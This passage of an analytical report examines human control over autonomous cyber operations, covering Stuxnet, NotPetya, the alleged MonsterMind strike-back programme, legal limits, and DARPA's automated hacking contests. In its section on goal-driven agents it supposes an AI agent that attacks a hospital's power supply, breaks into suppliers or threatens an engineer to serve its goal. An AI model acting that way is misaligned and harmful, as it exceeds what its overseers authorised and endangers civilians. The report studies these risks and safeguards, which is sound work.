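It is uncertain how much damage the worm did. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and Albright and colleagues consider Stuxnet a reasonable explanation. But these centrifuges often broke anyway, and the analysts could not confirm that Natanz used the regulators that the worm checked for. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) adds that outsiders do not know how many controllers the worm infected.

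Albright and colleagues thought that the worm had spread unintentionally. Langner rejects the popular story that it escaped from Natanz because of a programming error. He points out that it never tried random internet addresses. Instead, contractors carried infected laptops to their other clients, whose networks were linked to still more companies. The worm also sent its makers the name and address of each infected computer, so he concludes that they expected and accepted the wider spread. The two accounts are compatible if the spread was a side effect that the makers foresaw. Foresight matters because the legality of an attack depends partly on the harm the attacker could expect.

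### The expiry date and the limits of recall

The makers gave the worm an expiry date of 24 June 2012, three years after they released the first version that spread widely. On that day it stopped copying itself to USB sticks, according to Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died*. It had already stopped using one of its methods of spreading through networks on 1 June 2011. The worm also deleted itself from an infected USB stick after three infections.

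These limits restricted the worm's spread but did not repair controllers it had already altered. Lemos (2012), in *Stuxnet Includes Expiration Date to Halt Spread of Malware*, noted that Stuxnet was "not dead".

The makers could not repair the controllers either. Langner argues that they had no technical means of calling off the campaign, disputing accounts of a presidential decision to continue it when others were considering ending it. The worm contained nothing that could disable the malicious code on a controller, so somebody at Natanz would have had to reload clean programs. On their own, the makers could only have stopped adding new attacks.

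Stuxnet's makers had more control over infected Windows computers with an internet connection. They could send these computers new versions of the worm from their servers, and Symantec lists a function that uninstalls the worm. The makers lost their remaining online control in August 2010, when Iran's telecommunications provider blocked access to the servers.

The five decisions from the start of this report came out as follows.

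| Decision | Who or what made it | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | People decided to disrupt uranium enrichment | In the loop |
| Target | People fixed the configuration and the first organisations, and software picked every further computer and controller | In the loop for the type of target, out of the loop for each machine |
| Method | People wrote all the techniques, and software applied whichever fitted | Out of the loop once the worm was running |
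| Execution | Software started the sabotage when the configuration matched | Out of the loop |
| Stopping | Fixed dates ended some of the spreading, and the makers could update connected computers until August 2010 | On the loop for those computers until then, out of the loop for altered controllers |

The advance authorisation therefore strictly limited what the worm could sabotage but only loosely limited where it could spread. It also set no known end date for the sabotage.

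### What counts as an attack

The law of armed conflict restricts how the parties to a war may fight. It is doubtful that this law governed Stuxnet, since Iran was not openly at war with the suspected attackers. Separate rules on sovereignty, countermeasures and self-defence apply outside a war. Stuxnet is still a good test case for the law of armed conflict because much is known about the worm's target conditions.

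Many of the restrictions apply only to an "attack". Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an unofficial guide to the international law of cyber operations, counts any cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Breaking centrifuges would qualify, but copying a file would not, and infecting a computer that goes on working normally probably would not either. States disagree about cases in between, such as software that makes a computer unusable without physically damaging it.

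It is also unclear when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) suggests that it could begin when a person or object is directly in danger, or with a particular act, such as laying a mine. For Stuxnet, that act would be releasing the worm, but the danger may have started months later, when the worm reached a controller.

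Attackers have to judge the circumstances at the time of the attack, so it matters when the attack began. If it began with the release, one judgement might cover everything that followed. If each round of sabotage was a new attack, somebody should have made a new judgement every 27 days, but nobody was in a position to stop the next round.

### Whether a judgement can last for months

The law sets no fixed time limit for such judgements. Boulanin and colleagues found that, for most states, the limit depends on the surroundings. The more changeable the surroundings and the more likely civilians are to be present, the closer in time the judgement must be to the use of force. A judgement made at release may also remain valid longer under some rules than under others.

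Distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives. Stuxnet did quite well in one respect, because it checked the target's configuration just before acting and so reconfirmed part of the judgement made before release. That judgement was also less likely to be out of date, because a plant's equipment changes much more slowly than an office network.

But a plant's configuration doesn't show what the plant is for. If Iran had put Natanz to purely civilian use after the release, the equipment could have stayed the same, and the worm would still have attacked it. States and experts told Boulanin and colleagues that technical indicators are more reliable for objects that are military by nature, such as a base, than for a school that soldiers have turned into a headquarters. An enrichment plant is more like the school, since it can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

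**Proportionality** prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The makers could estimate much of the harm in advance, because the worm did little on computers that did not match its target. Their estimate of the advantage was more likely to go out of date. Langner reports that in the summer of 2010 Iran operated about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. If an official had approved the worm when spares were scarce, breaking a centrifuge would have achieved less by that summer, and the code had no way to adjust for the change.

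**Precautions** are the feasible steps that attackers must take to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians. The configuration check, the limit of three infections per USB stick and the expiry date all qualify, and they kept working without supervision. However, the law also requires "constant care" to spare civilians. The Tallinn experts take this to mean awareness of the situation throughout a cyber operation, and *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) applies the duty to autonomous cyber operations too. Stuxnet's makers received some information from infected computers, but none from Iran after the block in August 2010. The built-in precautions could not deal with anything the makers had failed to anticipate.

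**The duty to cancel or suspend** an attack applies when circumstances change so that the attack would become unlawful. A judgement made at release cannot satisfy this duty, because it depends on what people learn afterwards. Jensen accepts that nobody can call back a missile or a shell, and says the duty lasts until launch. But he also says all autonomous weapons, including cyber ones, must be able to cancel or suspend an attack in response to outside evidence or evidence they gather themselves. Stuxnet met only part of this standard. It left equipment alone if the configuration didn't match, but nobody could signal to it that the war aims had changed or that a ceasefire was in force.

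One defence is that precautions only have to be feasible, and a controller without an internet connection is hard to reach. The comparison with a missile is weak, though, because a missile flies for minutes and the worm was active for over a year. The makers could also have tried to give the sabotage its own expiry date, after which an altered controller would go back to normal, and this may not have required a connection.

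### NotPetya

The NotPetya worm had humans in much the same positions as Stuxnet but did far more harm. It appeared in June 2017, in a tampered update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used. It spread through company networks by itself and made the computers it reached unusable. The worm displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the data. It caused billions of dollars in damage, and its victims included the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The United States and several allies blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility.

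Like Stuxnet's makers, the attackers chose the objective and the starting point. The software then picked the individual computers and did the damage, and nobody could recall it. People's place in the loop was nearly identical in the two operations.

Stuxnet and NotPetya differed mainly in the conditions under which they caused damage. Stuxnet could infect a computer in a cement works without disrupting production, because it ran a check between infection and sabotage. NotPetya had no comparable check and could wreck almost any Windows computer it entered, so anyone who misjudged where it would spread would also misjudge whom it would harm.

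This makes a judgement made at release far less likely to remain correct. NotPetya's makers could know that the accounting program was popular in Ukraine, but not which foreign companies had networks connected to an office there. Under the law of armed conflict, an attack must be directed at a specific military objective and its effects must be limited as the law requires. A worm that wrecks whatever it reaches probably could not meet either condition.

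### Is the amount of human control the right question?

The contrast between the two worms supports Jensen's main argument. He says in *International Law Studies* that "fixating" on the amount of human control ignores the more important question of whether a weapon can select and attack targets lawfully. In his view, the rules on precautions require an analysis but do not say a human must carry it out. States have not agreed on such a requirement either. He argues that the standard should be the best possible application of the law, even if a machine can apply it better than a person.

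Jensen uses an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof to show how little control a person at the point of attack may have. A fighter pilot attacks in bad weather without seeing the target, relying on the aircraft's systems and a briefing from the targeting team. That team, which includes a lawyer, has already reviewed the target. The pilot is in the loop, but most of the legal work happened earlier. Jensen infers that responsibility belongs to everyone who plans or decides on an attack, including commanders and the people who develop and approve the weapon, so an autonomous weapon need not leave a gap in accountability.

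Jensen's position depends on being able to check whether a machine applies the law correctly. Testers may be able to do this for distinction by showing the software a thousand controllers and counting its mistakes. Proportionality is much harder to test, because military advantage has no unit of measurement and two sensible commanders may weigh it differently. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who asks how a system could learn the rule from precisely labelled examples when such labels are almost impossible to create. A review cannot establish that a machine judges proportionality correctly if nobody can say what the correct judgment is.

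Jensen answers that a state may not use a weapon that cannot apply the rule, and that weapons that learn need further reviews after the first. He also cites the lawyer Masahiro Kurosaki, who thinks the usual standard, the judgement of a reasonable military commander, could be adapted to machines. A reviewer might, for example, compare a system's decisions with those of a panel of experienced commanders and reject the system if it approves attacks that most of them would refuse. This would be useful, but it would test only situations the reviewers had thought of, and it would measure agreement with commanders, who can be wrong.

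A middle position, proposed in 2023, would require some human control over autonomous cyber operations, with the degree depending on the context. Software may be able to recognise a clear target in uncluttered surroundings, as when Stuxnet searched for a specific type of controller on an isolated network. On the internet, where civilians and armed forces share much of the same infrastructure, software is unlikely to comply with distinction and proportionality unless people can intervene in real time. These people would need training and a system they can understand, or automation bias could make their control meaningless.

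The proposal is hard to apply because software can move from one context to another. Stuxnet's target was on an isolated network, but the worm spread to more than 155 countries. An officer who assessed only the target network would have classified the operation as simple and needing little supervision. The proposal also leaves open who decides how complex a setting is, and a commander in a hurry has a reason to call it simple.

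A supporter could reply that the required control should depend on the most complex setting the software might reach. NotPetya would then have needed close supervision or a much stricter target check. Alternatively, different steps could have different rules, so that Stuxnet could copy itself under loose supervision but sabotage only under strict conditions. This second solution seems better, because a worm that sabotages nothing outside its target can spread into a complex network without doing much harm, although the owners of 100,000 infected computers would still have to clean them up.

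Jensen is probably right that the number of human approvals is a poor measure of legality. But he also asks that attackers be able to cancel an attack based on outside evidence, which in practice usually takes a person with a working connection. His standard would therefore require more human control than Stuxnet's makers had.

### From a configuration to a goal

Every controller either met Stuxnet's condition for attack or did not. Before release, Stuxnet's makers could read the condition, have a lawyer review it and test it on copies of the equipment. The same equipment would produce the same result a year later. An AI agent could instead receive a goal in ordinary language, such as "slow down enrichment at this plant", and work out for itself what to attack.

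If such an agent cannot reach the centrifuges, it might attack the plant's electricity supply instead, giving little weight to a hospital that depends on the same substation. It might also break into a supplier's computers or threaten an engineer. Each of these actions could serve the goal, so an officer who approves the goal also approves a range of targets that nobody has listed and that the officer may not have considered.

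Giving an agent a goal instead of a fixed target configuration weakens every judgement made at release. The main danger with a fixed configuration is that the world changes while the condition stays the same, but with a goal, what the agent treats as a target can change too. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that using an autonomous weapon would most likely be unlawful if its users cannot sufficiently foresee its behaviour and effects. They describe autonomous weapons as systems that work from target profiles written in advance, which an agent with only a goal lacks. Jensen's argument may not extend to such an agent either, since he covers weapons that use machine learning to adjust their decisions but leaves out "cognitive" ones.

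An agent's ability to interpret information gives it one advantage over Stuxnet's fixed code, because it might stop an attack if it found that a server now belonged to a clinic or that a ceasefire had begun. In principle, this would help with the duty to suspend an attack, where fixed code is weakest. But the agent would have to receive the news, treat it as true and give it more weight than its goal, and an adversary who understood this could plant a false ceasefire report to make it stop.

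An agent that depends on a large AI model in a data centre may also be easier to recall than a worm, because its operators can switch off the model. This would not work for a smaller model that travels with the software to an offline plant, and it would not undo damage already done.

A designer could combine the two approaches. The agent would interpret the goal when looking for a route, but a separate program that the agent could not change would allow a damaging step only if the equipment matched a fixed description and the authorisation had not expired. The hospital's substation would then be safe even if the agent mistakenly chose it as a target. The program would have to check every step that could do harm, including those on the way to the target, because the agent could, for example, crash a supplier's server while passing through it.

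## MonsterMind: the alleged programme for automatic counterattack

In August 2014 *Wired* published an interview in which Edward Snowden described a secret programme called MonsterMind. He said it belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA), where he had worked and which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. The software would watch internet traffic for the first signs of a foreign cyberattack and could counterattack without human involvement. It would have aimed at whichever machine appeared to be attacking, unlike Stuxnet, whose makers chose their target before they released the worm.

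### The evidence for the programme

Almost everything reported about MonsterMind comes from Snowden's own account. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, a wire report on the interview, describes it as "in the works". Other outlets made stronger claims. PBS News Hour said that the government "ran" the programme, and SecurityWeek wrote that "a leaked document showed" the NSA developing it. If such a document exists, it does not seem to be public.

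The ability to strike back is the least certain part. In a 2015 passage that Vignard quotes, James Bamford, who interviewed Snowden for *Wired*, wrote only that there were "indications" of it. The passage continues with Snowden asking what happens when the algorithms get it wrong. But the interview transcript published by the American TV series NOVA shows that he was answering a general question about automated return fire. He had just declined to discuss whether the NSA or US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, might build such a system.

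The NSA neither confirmed nor denied the programme. A spokeswoman declined to comment on specifics and said that Snowden should return to the United States to face the charges against him. This response is little evidence either way, since an intelligence agency might well give it whether or not the programme existed.

There is better evidence for a related system, TUTELAGE, which defends the Department of Defense's networks, according to the ACLU's *Tutelage* (2016). The NSA's *TUTELAGE 411* (2015), a set of slides from 2011 that *Der Spiegel* published, covers ways to warn of, redirect and exploit other people's attacks. Another leaked NSA slide (2015) shows a chain of detection, decision and "active response", which can block, reroute or alter traffic. So the NSA had, or was building, much of what MonsterMind would have needed. None of these descriptions mentions an automatic attack on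 a foreign machine, although "exploiting" an attack may involve reaching outside the defended network.

If Snowden was right that MonsterMind could strike back automatically, people would have set the objective but been out of the loop for the target, the method and the execution. The programmers' rules would have served as advance authorisation. Nothing public shows who would have approved those rules, whether an operator could have stopped a strike, or how long the operator would have had to do so.

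### Snowden's two objections

Snowden's first objection was that the software could retaliate against the wrong party. An attacker in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then retaliate against a Russian hospital. Snowden told NOVA that if an attacker hides behind a chain of hijacked computers, the victim sees only the last one.

The NSA has used the same trick, according to Techdirt's *Snowden Documents Show NSA Can't Keep Its Eyes On Its Own Papers* (2015). Its hackers sent stolen data to a "Scapegoat Target", somebody else's server, whose owner would look like the thief. An investigator who finds out who planted spyware may still not know everyone who benefits from it. For example, the NSA secretly tapped into South Korea's spying on North Korean networks, according to *NSA Secretly Hijacked Existing Malware to Spy on N. Korea, Others*.

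The software could also mistake harmless traffic for an attack. Snowden's example was a diagnostic message from a hospital. Such errors matter because attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic. Suppose a network receives a million harmless connections and 10 attacks a day, and the software detects every attack but wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless connections. It would strike back 20 times a day, and 10 of those strikes would hit senders of harmless traffic. If 8 of the 10 attacks came through other people's computers, only 2 of the 20 strikes would hit an attacker's machine. Perfect detection would remove the 10 false alarms, but 8 of the remaining 10 strikes would still hit third parties.

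His second objection was about privacy, because the NSA would have to intercept all traffic entering the United States to find the attacks in it. In remarks that IT World Canada quotes, he said this would violate the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches and seizures "for everyone, all the time". Lawyers could dispute whether software seizes messages by scanning them if no person reads them. The objection also depends on where the sensors are. TUTELAGE monitors traffic to and from military networks, which is far less than a whole country's communications.

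The two objections are connected, because better attribution requires more surveillance. Snowden said that investigators can trace an attack back through a chain of hijacked computers only by hacking each one or already watching every link. In 2010, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives concluded that tracing every interaction would be "impractical and quite likely unconstitutional", according to The Christian Science Monitor. A designer who limits surveillance to protect privacy must therefore accept more strikes on the wrong machine or give up automatic strikes.

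### Four responses and what they require

An automatic response doesn't have to be a counterattack. The table sorts the options by how far they reach.

| Response | Where the effect occurs | What a person needs to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the traffic | The defender's own network | That the traffic is probably harmful, and who would lose access |
| Deceiving the intruder, for example with a decoy server | Mostly the defender's own network | That this is an intruder, that the decoy holds nothing real, and that watching is worth the risk |
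| Disabling a machine abroad | Somebody else's computer | Who owns the machine, what depends on it, and whether disabling it would end the attack |
| Retaliating against a state | That state's computers, or its territory | Which state is legally responsible, how serious the attack was, and how the state is likely to react |

Defenders can block harmful traffic without attributing it, because it does harm no matter who sent it. This is one reason they already let software block it faster than anyone can watch.

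Deception that stays inside the network requires little more knowledge. The NSA could redirect an attack to a false target and study the malicious software there, according to Packet Storm's *NSA Hijacked Existing Malware To Spy On N. Korea*. But a defender could also leave a file for the intruder to steal that wipes any computer on which it is opened. The damage would occur abroad, so the defender would need to know as much as before a direct strike.

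A person has to know about a foreign machine before disabling it. To retaliate against a state, they also have to connect the machine to a hacker and the hacker to a government. The connection to a government can fail even when the connection to the hacker is certain. Snowden mentioned an independent hacker who happens to work from a government office, and a Chinese hacker who attacks the United States from an Iranian computer.

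American officials mainly distinguished blocking attacks from acting abroad. Dark Reading's *Obama Secret Order Authorizes Cybersecurity Strikebacks* reports that one official said in 2012 that cyber operations were those outside one's own networks, even if their purpose was defensive. Another said that the government always wanted to take "the least action necessary". The White House defined an emergency cyber action in the order, PPD-20, as one taken at the direction of the head of a department or agency, so a senior official had to be responsible for it. The definition does not specify whether that official could give the direction in advance, as a standing order to software.

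### An attack from a hospital

In an invented case, malicious software is erasing laptops at a country's land registry, at about one a minute. It receives commands from a server that belongs to a hospital in a neutral country. The registry's defensive software blocks the server's address at once, but some employees are working from home, and their laptops stay in contact with the server. The defensive software could stop the attack by disabling the server, but it cannot detect that a hacker from a third country controls the server, or that the hospital's wards use it to receive laboratory results.

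Suppose first that a human must approve the strike. An officer looks up the address, which takes two minutes, and finds that it belongs to a hospital. She calls the neutral country's cyber emergency team, and half an hour later the hospital's technicians disconnect the server from the internet without interrupting the laboratory results. The registry loses about 30 laptops during the delay. Server records suggesting where the hacker's commands came from arrive days later, far too late for the decision about the server but early enough for a government considering retaliation.

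Human approval could also go wrong. A tired officer might see "98% hostile" on the screen and approve the counterattack within ten seconds. Even if the figure is correct, it describes only the traffic, not who owns the server or who needs it.

Suppose the officer only supervises, and the software will strike in 60 seconds unless she vetoes it. She needs 20 seconds to notice the warning, two minutes to look up the address and 10 seconds to send the veto, so the strike happens 90 seconds before her veto could take effect. If the warning names the hospital, she may need only 10 seconds to decide, and her veto arrives with 20 seconds to spare. She could also veto every strike she doesn't have time to check, which would be sensible but would turn the system into one that needs her approval.

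With nobody present, the software strikes after five seconds, so only evidence that it can obtain in that time, or that people gave it earlier, can change the outcome. A list of hospital addresses would protect this server, unless the hospital rents it from a hosting company and the address is in that company's name. Hackers who learned of the list might route their attacks through hospitals. The software could then only block those attacks, and the registry would lose more laptops. A rule against striking neutral countries would be simpler and safer, but attackers could easily avoid strike-back by choosing a last relay in one of those countries.

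In all three versions, identifying the server's owner is the step most likely to prevent the mistake, and it takes little time. Finding out who sent the commands takes much longer. Even if the strike succeeded, the hacker might switch to another server.

### The law outside armed conflict

States agree that international law binds their cyber operations outside war, but they disagree about what it prohibits. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre, examines sovereignty, non-intervention, the use of force and self-defence.

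Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority within its territory. A growing number of states, including France, Germany, the Netherlands, Iran and New Zealand, regard it as a rule that a cyber operation can break. The United Kingdom regards it as a background principle, so in its view an operation is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on intervention. A US Department of Defense memo took a similar view in 2017, though the United States has since moved away from that view.

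States that accept the rule also disagree about when an operation breaks it. The French and Iranian positions suggest that any unauthorised entry is enough, while New Zealand says that not every intrusion counts. If the Stuxnet worm infected an office computer and did nothing else there, it violated sovereignty on the French view but not on New Zealand's. Most supporters of the rule agree that causing physical damage or undermining a government's functions violates sovereignty.

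The principle of non-intervention prohibits a state from coercing another in matters the other may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. Coercion implies intent, so a state that disables a foreign hospital's server by mistake would probably not breach the principle, because it was not trying to force the foreign government to do anything.

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states. Many states decide whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its scale and effects with those of a conventional attack, so an operation that kills people or destroys property is likely to count. Intent doesn't affect whether an operation is a use of force or whether it violates sovereignty. If patients died because their laboratory results never arrived, the state that disabled the server could have used force unlawfully without meaning to harm anybody.

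A state may use force in self-defence against an armed attack if its response is necessary and proportionate. Most states reserve the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, but the United States applies it to any illegal use of force and so could claim self-defence against less serious force. Australia also accepts self-defence before an attack, if the attacker is clearly committed to attacking and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. Its attorney-general gave the example of a devastating cyberattack that an enemy could launch "in a split second". Automation is most tempting in this case, but the software would have to infer an enemy's intentions before anything had happened.

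Most cyberattacks fall well short of an armed attack, so a state that strikes back would more often rely on the law of countermeasures, which the Australian paper does not cover. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make the responsible state stop. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, it must be proportionate and must not involve force. The injured state must normally first call on the other to stop, though it can skip some formalities in urgent cases. If it has misjudged the facts, it may itself be held responsible for acting unlawfully.

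The law of countermeasures would not justify the strike on the hospital, because it permits action only against a state that has broken the law, and the neutral country has not. A separate plea of necessity can excuse harm to an innocent state, but only if the danger is grave and imminent and there is no other way to avert it. A land registry's loss of one laptop a minute would be very unlikely to meet these conditions.

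### Does autonomy raise new legal questions?

The Australian paper concludes that the core legal issues are not new but that autonomy makes violations more likely. The issues are not new because the rules above mainly concern an operation's effects, so a state is responsible for a damaged hospital whether an officer typed the command or software chose it. The paper treats the software as a tool of the people who use it.

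For the second half, the paper uses a hypothetical defensive system called Chaos, which tries to block an attack and, if that fails, traces the source and disrupts the computers there. Most states would consider tracing alone lawful, as a kind of espionage. Disrupting the computers would probably violate sovereignty, and serious physical damage would probably be a use of force. To justify such damage as self-defence, Chaos would have to establish which state was responsible, recognise an armed attack, rule out peaceful alternatives and choose a proportionate response. According to the paper, Chaos would be riskier than an offensive operation, whose planners usually know the target and the expected effects beforehand.

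The paper's reasoning is convincing, but it is not backed by a count of violations. The comparison with offensive operations is weaker for an AI agent that is given only a goal, which the paper describes as less predictable than Stuxnet.

The claim that nothing is novel seems slightly too strong. The paper cites Germany's view that recognising an armed attack is a political decision within a legal framework, and says such decisions cannot be programmed in advance. Yet it accepts that a system able to make these assessments could lawfully act in self-defence. This leaves open whether a government may delegate a political decision to software at all. The paper also excludes attribution, the step that fails in the hospital case. A safer claim is that existing rules cover the effects of autonomous operations well but are less clear about who must decide.

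Its practical advice includes testing the software thoroughly and limiting how long it runs and how far it spreads. These limits would suit Stuxnet better than Chaos, because a system that strikes back once in five seconds can do its damage well within any time limit.

### Escalation and deterrence

Snowden's most serious warning was that an automatic counterattack could start a war. The argument needs several premises:

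1. The software will sometimes strike an innocent party, or hit a guilty one too hard.
2. The state that suffers the strike will notice it, trace it to the defender and take it for a deliberate attack.
3. That state will retaliate instead of complaining or asking for an explanation.
4. The two sides will continue to retaliate before anyone can establish what happened.
5. A human who had to approve the first strike would often have prevented it.

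The first premise is very likely true of any system that strikes often. The second is less certain, because a hospital may mistake the strike for an ordinary breakdown, and the defender may have hidden the evidence of its involvement.

The third is doubtful as a general rule. Snowden supported it by saying that American policy treats an aggressive cyber response as an act of war that can justify bombs and missiles. But a state can choose not to respond with missiles even when its policy allows it. By Snowden's own account, Iran retaliated for Stuxnet with a cyberattack that erased computers at Saudi Aramco, an oil company in a country allied with the United States.

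The fourth premise is most plausible if both sides have automatic systems. If only one does, the other side's officials still have time to call. The fifth depends on what the human can find out, as the hospital case shows. Human approval doesn't remove the danger. A memo in The Cipher Brief supported giving US Cyber Command more freedom to act but warned that it could drag the country into "unwanted fights".

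Supporters of automatic strike-back can reply that it may deter attacks. An attacker who would gamble on a human hesitating may hold back if an immediate counterstrike is certain. Automation makes the threat more credible because it doesn't depend on a person being willing to carry it out.

This reply fails for a secret programme, because a threat cannot deter people who have never heard of it. Two commentators made the point in 2014 by comparing MonsterMind to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet device that automatically retaliates against any nuclear attack but is unknown to the Americans. Popular Science's *Edward Snowden Reveals NSA’s MonsterMind Program* added that the stakes were far lower than in a nuclear war. Heather Roff, in Duck of Minerva's *Monstermind or the Doomsday Machine?*, also objected that a programmer cannot decide in advance what response will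 be proportionate. She assumed a single response for every attack. Software could choose among several, but somebody would still have to specify how it should weigh harm that has not yet occurred.

A government could solve the secrecy problem by announcing the system, but attribution would remain a problem. Attackers who route their traffic through other people's computers have little to fear from a counterattack on the last computer in the chain. A state could even use the system to damage relations between two rivals, by attacking the one that runs it through a hospital's computers in the other. The system would then automatically strike the hospital.

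Little direct evidence supports either argument. MonsterMind provides none, because nobody outside the government can confirm that it ever launched a counterattack. Iran's reaction to Stuxnet suggests that states do retaliate for cyberattacks, but people planned both operations, and neither led to open war. Deterrence is even harder to observe, because an attack that never happens leaves no trace. The risk of hitting the wrong machine is therefore a stronger argument against automatic strike-back than the risk of war.

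## Experiments with people approving, supervising or absent

Public contests offer better evidence than MonsterMind about software that attacks and defends computers without human help. The best known is the Cyber Grand Challenge, whose final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, organised it.

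### The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

Seven teams out of more than 100 qualified for the final, according to Communications of the ACM. They ranged from two people at the University of Idaho to engineers from Raytheon, a defence contractor. Each team had spent two years preparing a "cyber reasoning system", a program that finds, exploits and repairs flaws in other programs.

The format was capture the flag, in which hackers defend their own copies of some software and break into everyone else's. All seven machines received the same unfamiliar network services, in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014) prohibited human help with any of the reasoning, including writing repairs, on pain of disqualification. The computers' only data link to the outside world was a robot that moved Blu-ray discs. The builders could watch from a lounge but could not intervene,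 and DARPA's *Finalist Event Information* did not require them to attend.

People were therefore in the loop for the objective but out of it for the method and execution. The builders' only influence was the strategy they had programmed beforehand. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge* records that the final lasted 9 hours and 12 minutes and had 96 rounds, so rounds averaged just under six minutes.

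### How the scoring punished bad repairs

The easiest way to secure a program is to replace it with one that does nothing. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain how they designed the scoring to prevent this. In each round, a machine's score for a service was

score = availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ranged from 0 to 1, depending on whether the service still passed its tests and how much the repair had slowed or enlarged it. Security was 1 if any opponent broke in and 2 otherwise. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of the six opponents that the machine broke into.

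If a machine attacks nobody, an intact service with no intruder earns it 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 points a round, and a service that an opponent keeps breaking into earns 1. A perfect repair brings the score back to 2, but a repair that halves availability earns 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, the same as making no repair.

A machine that replaced a service also lost a full round of availability, scoring zero for that service while its opponents inspected the new version. Under constant attack, a perfect repair loses 1 point in the first round and regains it in the next, so it produces a net gain from the third round onwards. If nobody is attacking, the repair loses 2 points and brings no benefit.

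Many machines repaired more software than they needed to. Opponents broke into only 20 of the 82 sets of software, but one machine replaced all but three of its services, apparently without regard to whether anyone had attacked them. Price and colleagues conclude that machines would have scored better by waiting for a successful attack before making repairs. That approach suits the contest, where a machine lost one point a round for a break-in, but a hospital that waits for the first successful attack may lose its patient records.

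### The winner that stopped playing

ForAllSecure, a small company from Pittsburgh, won with a machine called Mayhem. It scored 270,042 points, about 3% more than the runner-up Xandra's 262,036. Shellphish's Mechanical Phish came third with 254,452. The seven machines wrote 421 pieces of security software. One machine found a variant of a notorious flaw in the email program Sendmail. Researchers had studied the flaw because automatic tools kept missing it.

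Mayhem won the contest although it did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds. *The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016), an analysis of the contest data, attributes the inactivity to Mayhem taking too long to receive data. Its services still ran and earned points. Each round lasted just under six minutes, so Mayhem was inactive for nearly three hours, and a supervisor with permission to restart the machine would have had plenty of time to do so.

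Other machines damaged themselves, and at least two significantly slowed their own services with faulty repairs. Raytheon's machine installed a repair that worked but took computing power from other programs on the same computer, according to MIT Technology Review's *Pentagon Bot Battle Shows How Computers Can Fix Their Own Flaws*. Another machine kept a replacement with zero availability because its builders had, at the last minute, removed the code that reacted to such failures. The contest system reported the failure to the machine, but nobody was allowed to act on the report.

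### Mayhem against human teams

The organisers of the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference in the same city, invited Mayhem to play against people the next day. DARPA (2016) quotes its programme manager, Mike Walker, as saying that any finish "save last place would be shocking". Mayhem finished last of 15.

The comparison was not entirely fair to either side. Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), which organised the DEF CON contest, had changed it to the machines' format, so the human teams played an unfamiliar game. But members of Mayhem's team say in ForAllSecure's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?* that configuration problems hampered their machine and that it was not always in last place. One of them still does not know how it would have done under equal conditions.

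This result applies to the software of 2016. Mayhem and its rivals searched for flaws mainly by feeding programs huge numbers of inputs and by analysing mathematically which inputs reach which parts of the code. They did not use large language models, the technology behind current AI agents.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA repeated the experiment with language models in the AI Cyber Challenge, whose final results it announced in August 2025. This time the machines looked for flaws in real open-source software, such as the file-transfer tool curl, and wrote repairs, rather than attacking one another. The organisers had planted most of the flaws so that they would not appear in the models' training data.

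Seven finalists, out of 42 entrants, ran without human help for about 143 hours. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. Teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), so a single failure could stop a system permanently, much as in Mayhem's case.

The results, from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), were these:

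| | Number |
|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 |
| Found by at least one machine | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired by at least one machine | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws that nobody had planted | 18 |
| Repairs submitted for real flaws | 11 |

In the semifinal a year earlier, the machines had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. The figures for the final combine all seven teams, so each machine may have done less well on its own. On average, a repair took 45 minutes and a task cost about $152. AI models have improved a lot since, so these figures probably understate what the same approach could do in 2026.

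A repair had to remove the flaw and keep the program working. The organisers also reduced a machine's score on a task if many of its submissions for that task were wrong. A machine that was wrong half the time lost 6%, and one that was wrong 60% of the time lost 13%. The small penalty encouraged teams to experiment, but a company whose repairs failed half the time would have to check all of them.

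The organisers checked the repairs by hand after the contest, and DARPA referred the real flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software. People were out of the loop for finding and repairing flaws but in the loop for deciding whether a repair reached anyone's computer. This division of work is easier for repairs than for strike-back, because a proposed repair can wait for a reviewer without affecting anybody.

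### Why a closed arena has no wrong targets

The defensive software in the hospital example could not identify the owner of the server sending commands. In 2016 DARPA deliberately made attribution impossible by hiding the origin of each connection from the competing machines. This was harmless because each machine could attack only six opponents, all of whom had agreed to take part, and the attacked computers held test software that no patient relied on.

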